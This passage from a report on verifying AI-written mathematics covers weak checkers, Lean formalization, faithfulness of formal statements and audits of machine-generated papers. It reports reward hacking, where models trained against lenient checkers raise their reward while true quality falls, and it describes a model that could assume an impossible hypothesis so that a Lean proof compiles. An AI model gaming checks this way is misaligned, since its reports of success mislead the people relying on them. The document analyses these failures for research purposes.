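Studies outside mathematics have measured the effect of training a model against a weak checker. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two checkers of medical answers. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a reference panel on 76% to 82% of judgments across medicine and science, and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the training reward rose sharply, but performance on a separate medical test peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, performance kept improving until the end of training.

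Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a model to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request by naming the features of the request that determined the decision. A program can work out those features, so they could measure the true quality of every response exactly. One imperfect checker tested only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision, and did not penalize irrelevant ones. After training with this checker, the model's reward from it was 0.94, but the true score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. A typical bad explanation named eight features when three were enough. Training on the exact score raised the true score to 0.87 on average.

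The same experiments suggest that consistent leniency does more harm than random error. Random mistakes weakened the training signal but gave the model no reliable way to earn a reward for bad work. If this carries over to proofs, a checker's overall error rate matters less than whether the bad proofs it accepts share a pattern that a prover can learn.

The evidence from proofs is thinner and more reassuring. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, first trained a small model to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, then rewarded it with scores from GPT-OSS-20B, which had a marking scheme for each problem. An experienced evaluator read a sample of the resulting proofs and found no clear sign that the model was exploiting the separate Gemini grader used for testing. They disagreed substantially on only one problem, where the evaluator found an algebraic error and too many gaps. The marking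 schemes may have helped by leaving the prover fewer ways to earn undeserved points. New research has no such schemes. (Prover-verifier games, which deliberately train provers to mislead a checker, come up later in connection with oversight.)

### Judging failed formal proofs

A prover that writes in Lean can't earn a reward for a proof with an invalid step, however convincing it looks. But Lean only accepts or rejects proofs, so an attempt that fails at the last step earns the same zero as one that was hopeless from the start. On hard problems, where every attempt fails, the prover learns nothing. Ulusan and colleagues built FormalRewardBench to test whether language models could provide a more informative reward.

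The benchmark contains 250 pairs of proofs, one correct and one incorrect, with 50 pairs for each of five kinds of error. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, and models trained to write Lean proofs did worst. The researchers think the Lean models did worst because they had learned to produce correct proofs but had no practice in recognising incorrect ones.

The results for each kind of error show how such a reward might go wrong. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which a model chose the correct proof in both orders. Random guessing would score 25%.

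| Incorrect proof | Claude Opus 4.5 | CompassJudger-14B | Gödel-V2-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small change | 46 | 28 | 8 |
| Comments defending the error | 52 | 34 | 28 |
| Python in place of Lean | 72 | 100 | 46 |
| Typical prover mistake | 50 | 12 | 18 |
| Long and sophisticated-looking | 60 | 2 | 22 |

CompassJudger, a model trained to compare answers, always detected when a proof was in the wrong language, but almost never chose correctly when the wrong proof was long and elaborate. A prover trained on its preferences would probably learn to write long, elaborate proofs. Claude did better on the long, elaborate wrong proofs than on those with one small change, but it had generated the errors, which may have affected its scores.

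The order of the proofs also affected the results. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B chose the correct proof 94.9% of the time when it came first and 9.8% when it came second, so it mostly chose whichever came first. Claude's figures were 85.0% and 69.7%.

Lean can already separate the correct proof from the incorrect one in every FormalRewardBench pair. A prover needs a way to rank two failed attempts by how close each came to a proof, which FormalRewardBench doesn't test. A model that scores badly on the benchmark is unlikely to assign partial credit well, but a high score wouldn't show that a model could recognise progress.

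## Translating proofs into a language a computer can check

A model that reads an ordinary proof has to judge, at every gap, whether the missing step exists. A proof in Lean has no gaps, because a small program called the *kernel* checks every inference down to the axioms. The difficulty is in translating the theorem, and perhaps the argument for it, into Lean. Having a model do this translation is called *autoformalization*.

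### What a successful check guarantees

In Lean, a statement such as "2 + 3 = 5" is a *type*, and a proof of it is a *term* of that type, much as 7 is a term of the type of whole numbers. Lean's kernel works out the type of a proposed proof and checks that it matches the statement. People usually write short commands, and Lean's automation builds the term from them. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that nobody has to trust the automation, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof it produces. For the same reason, nobody has to trust a language model that wrote the commands.

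People still have to trust the kernel, the axioms, the definitions and the statement. The axioms are the easiest to inspect. Most mathematics in Lean uses the same three, and Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on. That list also shows any extra axiom and any use of `sorry`, a placeholder that lets an unfinished proof compile.

Definitions take more care, because every function in Lean has to return a value for every input of the right type. Lean sets the square root of a negative number to 0, for example. Mickus and Petkevičius (2026) point out in *ProofVMM* that the inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2, which normally requires a and b to be non-negative, can therefore be proved in Lean whenever a + b ≥ 0. With a = 10 and b = −1, it becomes 0 ≤ 4.5, but only because Lean treats √(−10) as 0.

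Most projects take their definitions from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, which contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions (Hales, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2026). People have to inspect any definitions not in Mathlib. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, not counting any proof.

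The Riemann hypothesis needed no new definitions. It is the claim that all zeros of the Riemann zeta function, except the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, lie on a single vertical line. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who had announced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the hypothesis. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof because experts had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, the code compiled, two comparison tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several proof checkers accepted it.

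In *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, Schiller (2026) compiled the code independently, which took 52 hours on a 20-core machine. Rechecking the finished proof is much quicker. One independent kernel, nanoda, took less than half an hour on the machine used in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). None of these checks required anyone to understand the proof.

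A critic, Nielsen, objected that the code didn't prove the hypothesis because it defined one of the proof's geometric conditions as `True`, so the condition always held. Schiller confirmed that the code did this but rejected Nielsen's conclusion. The proof creates evidence for the trivial condition and passes it along, but among the 1,478,219 theorems, definitions and other items the proof depends on, Schiller found none that extracts information from this evidence.

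Even if the condition did play a part, it could not make the theorem false. One of Schiller's small examples packages the fact `True` with the fact 5 = 2 + 3, then proves 5 = 2 + 3 by extracting the second fact. The detour is pointless, but the conclusion follows. A pointless step in an ordinary paper may be a sign that the author has lost track of the argument, but a sound Lean kernel accepts a proof only if its conclusion follows from the axioms, whether or not every step is useful.

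### The bound that the passage lacks

The earlier passage about fₙ(x) = n x (1 − x²)ⁿ cited dominated convergence without a single integrable function above the whole sequence. Among the hypotheses of Mathlib's version of the theorem are the following, written here for functions of a real number:

```
(bound : ℝ → ℝ)
(bound_integrable : Integrable bound μ)
(h_bound : ∀ n, ∀ᵐ x ∂μ, ‖F n x‖ ≤ bound x)
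```

Here `F n` is the n-th function and μ is ordinary length on the interval. The last line requires that, for every n, `F n` lies below `bound` at almost every x. Because `bound` comes before "for every n", it can't depend on n.

The bounds in the passage depend on n. Anyone translating it would have to supply a single function for `bound` and prove that it is integrable, but no suitable function exists. In the valid variant, with n^(3/4) in place of n, they could supply 1/√x and prove the two conditions. Lean would therefore accept a translation of the variant but not of the passage, even though the two look nearly the same on paper.

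Translation into Lean would also stop the incoherent argument about primes, which used "dense" in two senses. Lean has separate definitions for a set of whole numbers having positive density and a subset of a topological space being dense. A proof of one property has the wrong type for a theorem that requires the other, so the kernel rejects the step.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A model under pressure to produce something that compiles could get around the missing bound by assuming it:

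```
theorem integrals_tend_to_zero (g : ℝ → ℝ)
    (hg : IntegrableOn g (Set.Icc 0 1))
    (h : ∀ n : ℕ, ∀ x ∈ Set.Icc (0 : ℝ) 1,
      n * x * (1 - x ^ 2) ^ n ≤ g x) :
    Tendsto (fun n : ℕ => ∫ x in (0 : ℝ)..1,
      n * x * (1 - x ^ 2) ^ n) atTop (𝓝 0)
```

In words, if an integrable function g lies above every fₙ on [0, 1], then the integrals of the fₙ tend to 0. No such g exists, so the theorem is vacuously true, and the actual integrals still tend to 1/2. One could use the same hypotheses to prove any other limit, such as 7. Yet the name and the conclusion match the passage, the hypotheses look like the usual ones for dominated convergence, and the proof needs no unusual axioms.

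A reviewer can check for inconsistent hypotheses by trying to derive a contradiction from them alone, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the hypotheses are consistent.

Other mistranslations change the theorem less drastically. If a model adds the assumptions a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 1 to the inequality about √(ab), the result is true and useful but doesn't cover the original claim. A mistake can also make a statement false. Xena's version of Fermat's last theorem lets a, b and c be any of Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. *h1* (2026) describes a formal variant of the four-dimensional smooth Poincaré conjecture that omitted the standard condition that any two points in a space have non-overlapping neighbourhoods. Someone disproved that version in Lean, but the disproof has no bearing on the real conjecture.

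People make such mistakes too. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), the researchers counted two "solutions" as failures because both answered only a weakened statement that the researchers themselves had written.

For problems with a single answer, *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) checks whether Lean accepts proofs for two different answers. If it does, the Lean statement must be wrong. This test finds only some mistranslations, but a reviewer can use it without interpreting the code.

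Mickus and Petkevičius measured how far a result labelled "Proved" can fall short of the intended claim. They audited ten missions on Prove2Me, a platform where people and models were trying to find faster algorithms for multiplying whole numbers. Five missions were marked "Proved", but only three of those established the full claim. The other two covered only special cases with fixed constants. The share marked "Proved" was higher among individual entries, at 254 of 289 (87.9%), because most entries were intermediate results. In one session, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 21 valid auxiliary theorems but made no progress on its target.

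Other small samples show the same problem. For one conjecture in *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), the judges evaluated four Lean submissions. One was a complete proof, one proved only partial results, and two did not formalize the theorem. Among the 290 or so papers with Lean code that OpenAI released in October 2026, Xena counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. These samples are too different from each other to give a general rate of unfaithful translation.

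Models can compare a Lean statement with the original, but they sometimes accept a weaker statement or fail to recognise a correct one. Mickus and Petkevičius cite results from LeanTrail, a tool for matching papers with Lean code. Of the results that Gemini 3.8 Flash judged to be formalized, 17.9% had a Lean statement weaker than the original. GPT-6 Sol never made this mistake, but it recognised only 52.4% of the results that had been formalized.

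*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues that no program can remove the need for judgment here. Checking mechanically that a formal statement matches an informal question requires a formal version of the question, and someone then has to check that version. Eventually a person has to decide that a piece of code means what was intended. This can be much less work than refereeing, though. Once the kernel has accepted a complete proof, Mickus and Petkevičius require an audit only of the final statement and the definitions it relies on, not of the intermediate lemmas.

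### Proving the theorem or testing the argument

*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes between translating a written proof into Lean and using it as a guide to find any Lean proof of the same theorem. If the theorem is stated faithfully in Lean, any proof is enough to show that it is true, but only a translation that follows the author's argument can show whether that argument works.

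A model asked to formalize the circular proof about ℚ(√5) could silently repair it by replacing the circular part with the short standard argument. Lean would accept the repaired version, which proves the theorem, but the original proof would still be circular.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that something similar happened when OpenAI announced in September 2026 that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up under an external force. They contend that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but if they're right, readers can't treat it as a check of the written argument.

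They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder, in a precise sense, than the halting problem, which no program can solve. So no procedure can faithfully translate every possible text. Models may still be able to translate ordinary papers, most of which are written so that specialists will understand them.

A failed translation is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the proof may be bad or the translator may be weak. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalized all seven target theorems from two research papers on Erdős problems. Aristotle, a commercial agent, failed on both papers after tens of hours. Since the theorems had Lean proofs, Aristotle's failures were not evidence against the theorems. According to *MathAdv* (2026), many failed Lean proofs start with a reasonable idea but then skip a necessary step, cite library results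 that don't exist or repeat a command without progress.

Gaps in the library can also prevent a translation. Adamczewski and Bloom note that an argument may rely on standard results that Mathlib lacks, and that recreating them can take more work than formalizing the argument itself. A failed translation should therefore usually count as inconclusive. It becomes evidence of an error when someone also proves in Lean that a particular step is false.

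### Using Lean to find the first error

*FaithSieve*, from August 2026, applies this rule to individual steps. Pseudo-Formalization, described earlier, leaves all the checking to models. In FaithSieve, models do the translating and some of the judging, while Lean provides evidence about particular claims:

1. A model breaks each written step into small transitions. For each one it records the available assumptions and the current goal, before and after. If a proof splits into cases, for instance, one branch gains the assumption "m is odd" and the other "m is even".
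2. The model rates how suspicious each transition looks. It selects the earliest suspicious one for closer checking, along with a few that come before it.
3. It writes down what has to be true for each selected transition to be valid. For a split into cases, the cases must cover every possibility.
4. It translates that claim into Lean and scores the translation for faithfulness. If the score is too low, it revises the translation.
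5. Another agent tries to prove the claim if it looks right, or to refute it if it looks wrong. A timeout counts as inconclusive.
6. The system reports the earliest step with reliable evidence against it. If there is none, a model weighs all the evidence and decides.

Checking each step separately matters because a strong prover can otherwise reach the conclusion without using the faulty step. Suppose a proof derives b from a, and then c from b. A Lean proof that a implies c doesn't show that either step was valid.

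The faithfulness score is

√(P × C) × H,

where P measures how well the translation preserves the premises, C does the same for the conclusion, and H is an overall rating that covers faults such as a reversed implication. All three range from 0 to 1. If a translation keeps the conclusion but loses half the premises, and H is 0.9, the score is √0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.64. If it replaces the conclusion entirely, the score is 0. A model supplies all three numbers, so this filter can also make mistakes.

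The researchers tested the system on 350 olympiad-style proofs. A response counted as right if it accepted a valid proof or named the first wrong step in a flawed one. The table gives the percentage of right responses with a large model and with a small one.

| Method | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Model judges the proof directly | 72.3 | 53.7 |
| Small transitions, no formal checks | 73.4 | 71.1 |
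| Full system | 81.4 | 74.0 |
| Full system, weaker faithfulness filter | 70.9 | 70.9 |
| Full system, no small transitions | 60.9 | 62.3 |

The formal checks added eight points for GPT-5.4, which was most of its gain. They added only three points for the much smaller Qwen model, which gained mostly from the splitting.

With a weaker faithfulness filter, GPT-5.4 did no better than when it judged the proofs directly. The filter let through valid Lean proofs of slightly mistranslated statements, and this evidence misled the final decision. Lean accepted no invalid proofs in those runs.

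On 200 university-level proofs, the full system raised GPT-5.4's score from 75.0% to 84.5%. Accuracy on verdicts alone rose by a little over five percentage points on both sets, to 93.7% on the olympiad proofs and 92.5% on the university ones. The olympiad problems were all in algebra and number theory, so the results don't show how well the method works in geometry or combinatorics.

### How far automatic translation has come

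People once needed years to formalize a major theorem. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and contains about 500,000 lines. In September 2025, a system from the company Math Inc. needed human guidance when it got stuck formalizing the prime number theorem. In March 2026, the company announced an automatic formalization of the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an automatic formalization of Fermat's last theorem, with 13 million lines written in 11 days.

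Proofs can now be formalized very soon after they are found. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A Lean version was ready the next day, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

Translating a known proof is still much easier than finding a new one. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri et al., May 2026) reported an agent that resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems in Lean, for a few hundred dollars each. FrontierMath Erdős, described earlier, is a harder set of problems, and only GPT-6 Astra resolved any of them.

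Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of their 68 statements from Formal Conjectures, an open library maintained by Google DeepMind. Where the library had several versions of a problem, Bloom chose the one that best represented it. A model translated the other 18 statements, and Bloom reviewed each. A program called Comparator accepts a proof only if its statement, and every definition the statement depends on, is identical to the trusted version. This prevents a model from making a problem easier by redefining one of its terms. Comparator also allows only the three standard axioms and rechecks the entire proof with the kernel.

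They also reviewed Chaudhuri and colleagues' nine results, which belonged to seven Erdős problems. They consider four of those problems unambiguously resolved. Some of the other results concerned variants or parts of a larger problem. The answer to one problem depends on which definition of "density" is used. The agent disproved the claim for one definition and proved it for another, and a third version remains open. Each Lean proof is correct, but someone who knows the problem still has to say which version Erdős meant.

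The website Left to Solve, where anyone can set an AI agent to work on an open problem, is a larger-scale example. Its homepage lists 57,410 problems, of which only 1,939 already had a Lean statement, and says that a proof checker, not a person, decides whether a proof counts. Within days, Tom's Guide ran the headline *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*. Richard DeMillo, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, replied in Number 10's *SP-03* (2026) that thousands of the accepted proofs still needed adjudication, and that many were already labelled as addressing the wrong question. DeMillo is a long-standing critic of formal verification and gives no figure for "many", but his complaint is plausible because a proof checker doesn't check whether a statement matches the open problem it is named after.

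The same uncertainty affects what may be the largest formal audit of published mathematics. The only source for it here is a brief DoNews item, *谷歌用AI形式化验证2.4万篇数学论文，1109篇关键结论被证伪*, which is labelled as written by a model. It reports that Google released 43 repositories between 2 and 4 December 2026, containing Lean formalizations of about 24,000 mathematics and computer science papers, made partly with Google DeepMind's tools. According to the headline, the audit refuted key conclusions in 1,109 papers, or nearly 5%.

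The text beneath the headline supports a weaker claim. It attributes most of the 1,109 flags to Lean statements that relied on unverified axioms or differed from the originals, for instance by simplifying them. If that is right, many of the flags mark faulty translations, and the 5% is not an error rate for published mathematics.

### DeMillo and Lipton's objections

In 1979, DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process in which people read its proof, criticise it, simplify it and use it elsewhere. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, apply this view to machine-written Lean proofs and raise objections about specification, regress and utility.

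DeMillo and Lipton's objection about specification is that a formal proof is only as good as its definitions. Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, fails for some solids with flat faces, though it once seemed to hold for all of them. A solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians argued for about a century before settling which solids the theorem was about. DeMillo and Lipton warn that a model that misreads a definition can produce a flawless proof of an irrelevant theorem.

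The mistranslations described above show that this danger is real. DeMillo and Lipton also predict that, for truly interesting theorems, definitions will keep changing and formal provers "will always report *FAILED*". The Lean proofs of Fermat's last theorem and the Riemann hypothesis refute that prediction. The objection is strongest for theorems that need thousands of lines of new definitions, which few people have read.

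The regress objection is that the checker itself needs checking. A kernel is a program written by people, and it relies on a compiler and an operating system that may also have faults. A recent failure supports this objection. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for transforming whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug, and so did nanoda.

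DeMillo and Lipton blame blind spots that the two checkers shared, but Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the false proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, but the proof had passed a week-old version. A third checker, lean4lean, did share the kernel's bug, because the relevant part of its code was ported from the kernel. Lean's developers released a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

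People disagree about how much a second checker adds. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, written the same week, Paulson (2026) said he knew of no case where an independent checker had detected an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system specialised in cybersecurity had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. These mistakes show that a separately written checker can fail in different places, though they came from a deliberate search for bugs and not from proofs that anyone was relying on.

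The checks on the Riemann hypothesis went further. Two of the programs that accepted the proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities also ran the checks on an exported copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not affect them. We still have to trust the hardware and set theory, but for the result to be wrong, several programs in different languages would all have to fail on the same proof.

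DeMillo and Lipton also warn that one false theorem in a shared library would let people prove anything. This is logically correct, and the risk grows as more proofs depend on the same library. However, after repairing a kernel, people can recheck the old proofs with it, and any that depended on the bug will fail. By contrast, nobody can referee the whole mathematical literature again. The kernel checks the finished proof wherever it came from, so the reasoning of the model that wrote it doesn't belong on DeMillo and Lipton's list of things to trust.

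Their last objection would apply even if every check were perfect. They argue that a proof nobody can read conveys a single bit of information, "verified" or "not verified", and that it is effectively useless if a graduate student can't learn a new idea from it.

Someone deciding whether to rely on a theorem often needs to know only whether its proof has been verified. Hales, for example, values mathematics above all for its consistency and its reliability in support of science. But a "not verified" result is much less useful. A good referee can tell an author which idea failed and whether the rest can be saved, while a failed formalization may reveal only that Mathlib lacks a lemma. Even after a success, understanding has to come from somewhere else. When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann hypothesis, they were still looking forward to mathematicians explaining the new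 ideas in its proof.

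## Checking research papers and new results

Most research papers have no Lean proof, so someone still has to read them. A full paper is harder to check than a competition proof because it is longer and may contain dozens of lemmas, and a mistake in one of them may or may not affect the main result.

A paper also relies on other papers. *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games via Conditional Relative Entropy* (2026), a paper on quantum games, cites a section and Lemma 31 of another author's manuscript dated 17 September 2010. A checker that looked up a different version might find a different statement under that number. *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games with Gap Exponent Three* (2026) uses three results from an earlier report as "black boxes", without reproving them. If a borrowed result is wrong, a checker could confirm every line of such a paper and still pass a false theorem.

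Specialists leave out assumptions that everyone in their field makes, so Sun's step-by-step agent rejected three proofs that experts had accepted. A new theorem also has no reference solution, and often nobody knows for certain whether it is true. Researchers who want to test a checker therefore need papers with known errors.

### Papers with known errors

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents such a test, called SPOT. It has 83 papers from ten fields, published from 2024 onwards, containing 91 errors. The researchers found the papers through withdrawal notices and PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published work, and kept only errors that the papers' authors had admitted. Of these errors, 37 are in equations or proofs, and most of the others are duplicated figures or inconsistent data.

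Each model received a whole paper, averaging about 13,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 17 images, and had to list every error with its location. A reported error counted as correct if its location was right and GPT-4.1 judged that it described the same error as the annotation.

OpenAI's o3 did best, finding 21.1% of the errors, and 6.1% of its objections matched a known error. These rates imply roughly 300 objections across the 83 papers, about 19 of which matched. It did much better on equations and proofs, where it found 62.6% of the errors at least once in four runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 36.4%, and the other four models in that comparison found less than 5%. The four-run figures overstate how useful the models would be in practice, because a person using one this way would have to go through four lists of mostly unmatched objections.

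Experts in mathematics and materials science also read some of the models' answers. They found that the models misunderstood calculations that the paper did not fully spell out, and that they overlooked the field's conventions, as a student might.

Real errors that an author has clearly admitted are scarce, so *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used planted ones. It had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 alter papers accepted at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, so that one of each paper's key claims no longer held. This gave 713 paper-error pairs. Models then ranked the passages they thought most likely to contain the error.

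| Checker | Error in top 3 passages | Error in top 10 passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

A reviewer who read all ten passages GPT-5 chose would have missed the error in about six in ten papers. Gemini came last on the longer list, even though it had inserted most of the errors.

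The wording of a request can affect how well a model finds errors. Xi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 13 papers in which GPT-4 struggled to find flaws when asked to review a paper, but did better when asked specifically for errors. A general review covers novelty and clarity, among other things, and a model can write a plausible one without testing the argument.

SPOT and FLAWS date from 2025, and the best models are now much better than the ones they tested. In Barkallah and colleagues' 2026 test on research papers, models found around 60% of the known errors. This isn't comparable with o3's 21.1%, because the 2026 test covered only mathematics and models only had to locate each error.

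There is little evidence about how well models check derivations in physics, statistics and machine-learning theory. SPOT includes physics and computer science papers, whose errors are mostly in equations and proofs, but it has only 37 such errors across all fields, too few to tell us much about any one field. It has four errors in statistical reporting. FLAWS consists entirely of machine-learning papers, but its planted errors can be in experiments as well as derivations. A model that scores well on pure mathematics may not do as well on a physics paper, where an author might drop a term because it is small and expect readers to know why.

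### Flags on published papers

SPOT counts every objection that doesn't match its list of known errors as a false alarm. Son and colleagues thought that errors outside the list were very unlikely. A larger audit from December 2025 gives some reason to doubt this.

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in the formulas, derivations, calculations, figures and tables of papers from leading AI conferences and a journal. Experts reviewed 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263 (83%). The checker reported an average of 3.8 mistakes per NeurIPS paper in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025. If most of these are real, a published paper typically contains several mistakes that nobody has reported, and SPOT would count them as false positives if a model found them.

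Most of the mistakes were minor, however. The 83% covers mislabelled tables as well as invalid derivations, so it doesn't show how often the checker was right about derivations. It also doesn't account for mistakes the checker missed.

Mathematicians have also begun using AI to check papers they read. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI on a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged a mistake in five, and Castillo-Ramirez confirmed all five. Counterexamples to stated theorems revealed some of the mistakes, as in MathArena's much larger search.

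One of the papers was Castillo-Ramirez's own, from 2023, whose last section contains a subtle calculation. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol reported that the proof of Theorem 17 misdescribed the kernels of certain maps, but that the theorem still seemed to hold once the description was corrected. A co-author had independently pointed out the same problem a few months earlier, which is good evidence that the model had understood the proof.

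Five confirmations out of five is a small sample, compatible with a true confirmation rate as low as about 55%. Castillo-Ramirez doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers and doesn't take a lack of reported mistakes as proof that a paper is correct.

Using a checker to look for errors is attractive mainly because each objection takes little work to verify. If someone says that Lemma 3.2 fails for n = 2 and shows why, a mathematician can check this in a few minutes, while certifying every proof in the paper could take weeks. A checker that misses many errors can still be worth using on published papers if its objections are specific and usually right.

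### Fluent answers to research problems

Published papers have had at least some human involvement. In First Proof, the project whose problems appeared in the tests of step-by-step checking, experts examined text that came straight from a model.

Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* describes the first round, in February 2026. Eleven mathematicians set ten lemmas from their own unpublished research, each about the size of a problem they might give a talented graduate student. In the team's own trials, models produced confident proofs of all ten, and two were correct. One of those two problems already had a nearly identical proof in the literature. For another problem, an archived copy of the author's website contained a sketch of the proof, but the models failed to fill in its gaps.

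Many other people submitted solutions. Scientific American called most of them "very convincing nonsense", and experts began to question several that had at first looked credible. OpenAI submitted ten solutions that an internal model had produced with feedback from human mathematicians, and believed that six had a high chance of being correct. Mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six. Fluent writing and the submitters' confidence were therefore not enough to show that a proof was correct.

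For the second round, in June, the organisers paid expert graders and admitted only systems that would follow their rules. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best entry, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, got six or seven of ten problems essentially right, while OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 Pro got four or five. The best entry used the same ChatGPT model but let it consult a "council" of other models when it got stuck.

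Scores were given as ranges because even expert graders could not always agree with confidence on whether a proof passed. The standard was the one journals use for "accept with minor revisions", so a proof could pass with flaws if they were minor and probably easy to fix. The same uncertainty affects any model trained or tested on such labels.

The graders met at Harvard for two days. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called grading an AI-generated solution "kind of a painful, thankless task". The answers contained mathematical errors and left out many citations. Missing citations deny people the credit they deserve and also make the answers harder to check, because a reader who doesn't know where a result comes from can't look up its hypotheses.

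Like Aletheia, these systems use models to check and revise answers, but more checking did not reliably prevent wrong answers. The organisers sometimes saw charges of nearly $1,000 for a single wrong answer.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 open problems. In the second round of First Proof, graders marked 40 answers in two days, if each of the four systems gave one answer to each problem. At that rate, they would need 36 days for 722 manuscripts, many of which are far longer than a lemma. One, on the Riemann zeta function, has 199 pages.

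OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), and that number affects how far to trust the 372 released results. About 3,600 of the problems have no released result. If OpenAI's own screening had passed flawed proofs for just 1% of that number, about 36 of the released results would be wrong.

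Lean removes this risk for part of the collection. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts complete Lean proofs for 42% of it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. By either count, most of the results had no formal proof when they came out, and some of the Lean code did not state the main theorem of its paper. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which outsiders can sometimes check quickly.

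OpenAI presented the manuscripts with a warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*).

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of one sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and with it a construction that the other two used. One of the three dealt with the algebraicity of Weil classes, a question in algebraic geometry.

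This error was fatal, unlike the sign error in the earlier proof about the circle. It also spread to the two manuscripts that relied on the construction, where a check of one paper at a time could easily have missed it. A reader who took the construction as given might have found nothing wrong in either manuscript. To catch the problem, a checker would have had to trace the dependency back to its source or test the construction itself.

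Other manuscripts in the release have similar connections. The proof about Hilbert's tenth problem, which concerns whether an algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two other new results in the collection. No outsider had confirmed those two results when Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October. If each of the three manuscripts independently had a 95% chance of being sound, the proof as a whole would have a chance of 0.95³, or about 86%. Four other manuscripts cite the one on the zeta function, which is a much firmer basis because it came with a Lean proof whose statement is only nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition.

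By 9 October, OpenAI had also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). The changes included repairing proofs, correcting statements and an outdated citation, and clarifying hypotheses and dependencies. A spokesperson said the company tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws papers it can't repair.

The withdrawn and revised manuscripts make up 17 of the 722, or 2.4%. This figure includes only problems found in the first three days, when specialists could have read just a small part of the collection closely, and some of the 14 revisions did not concern mathematical errors, so it is not an error rate for the collection. Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal for new mathematics.

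### A condition the wrong way round

An earlier OpenAI proof had an error that did not spread. The proof concerned games in which a referee questions two separated players, who can't communicate but may share entangled quantum particles. Suppose their best strategy wins one round with probability 1 − ε. If they play n rounds at once and have to win them all, their chance can be higher than (1 − ε)ⁿ, because they can coordinate their answers across rounds. OpenAI's proof showed that this chance still shrinks exponentially as n grows.

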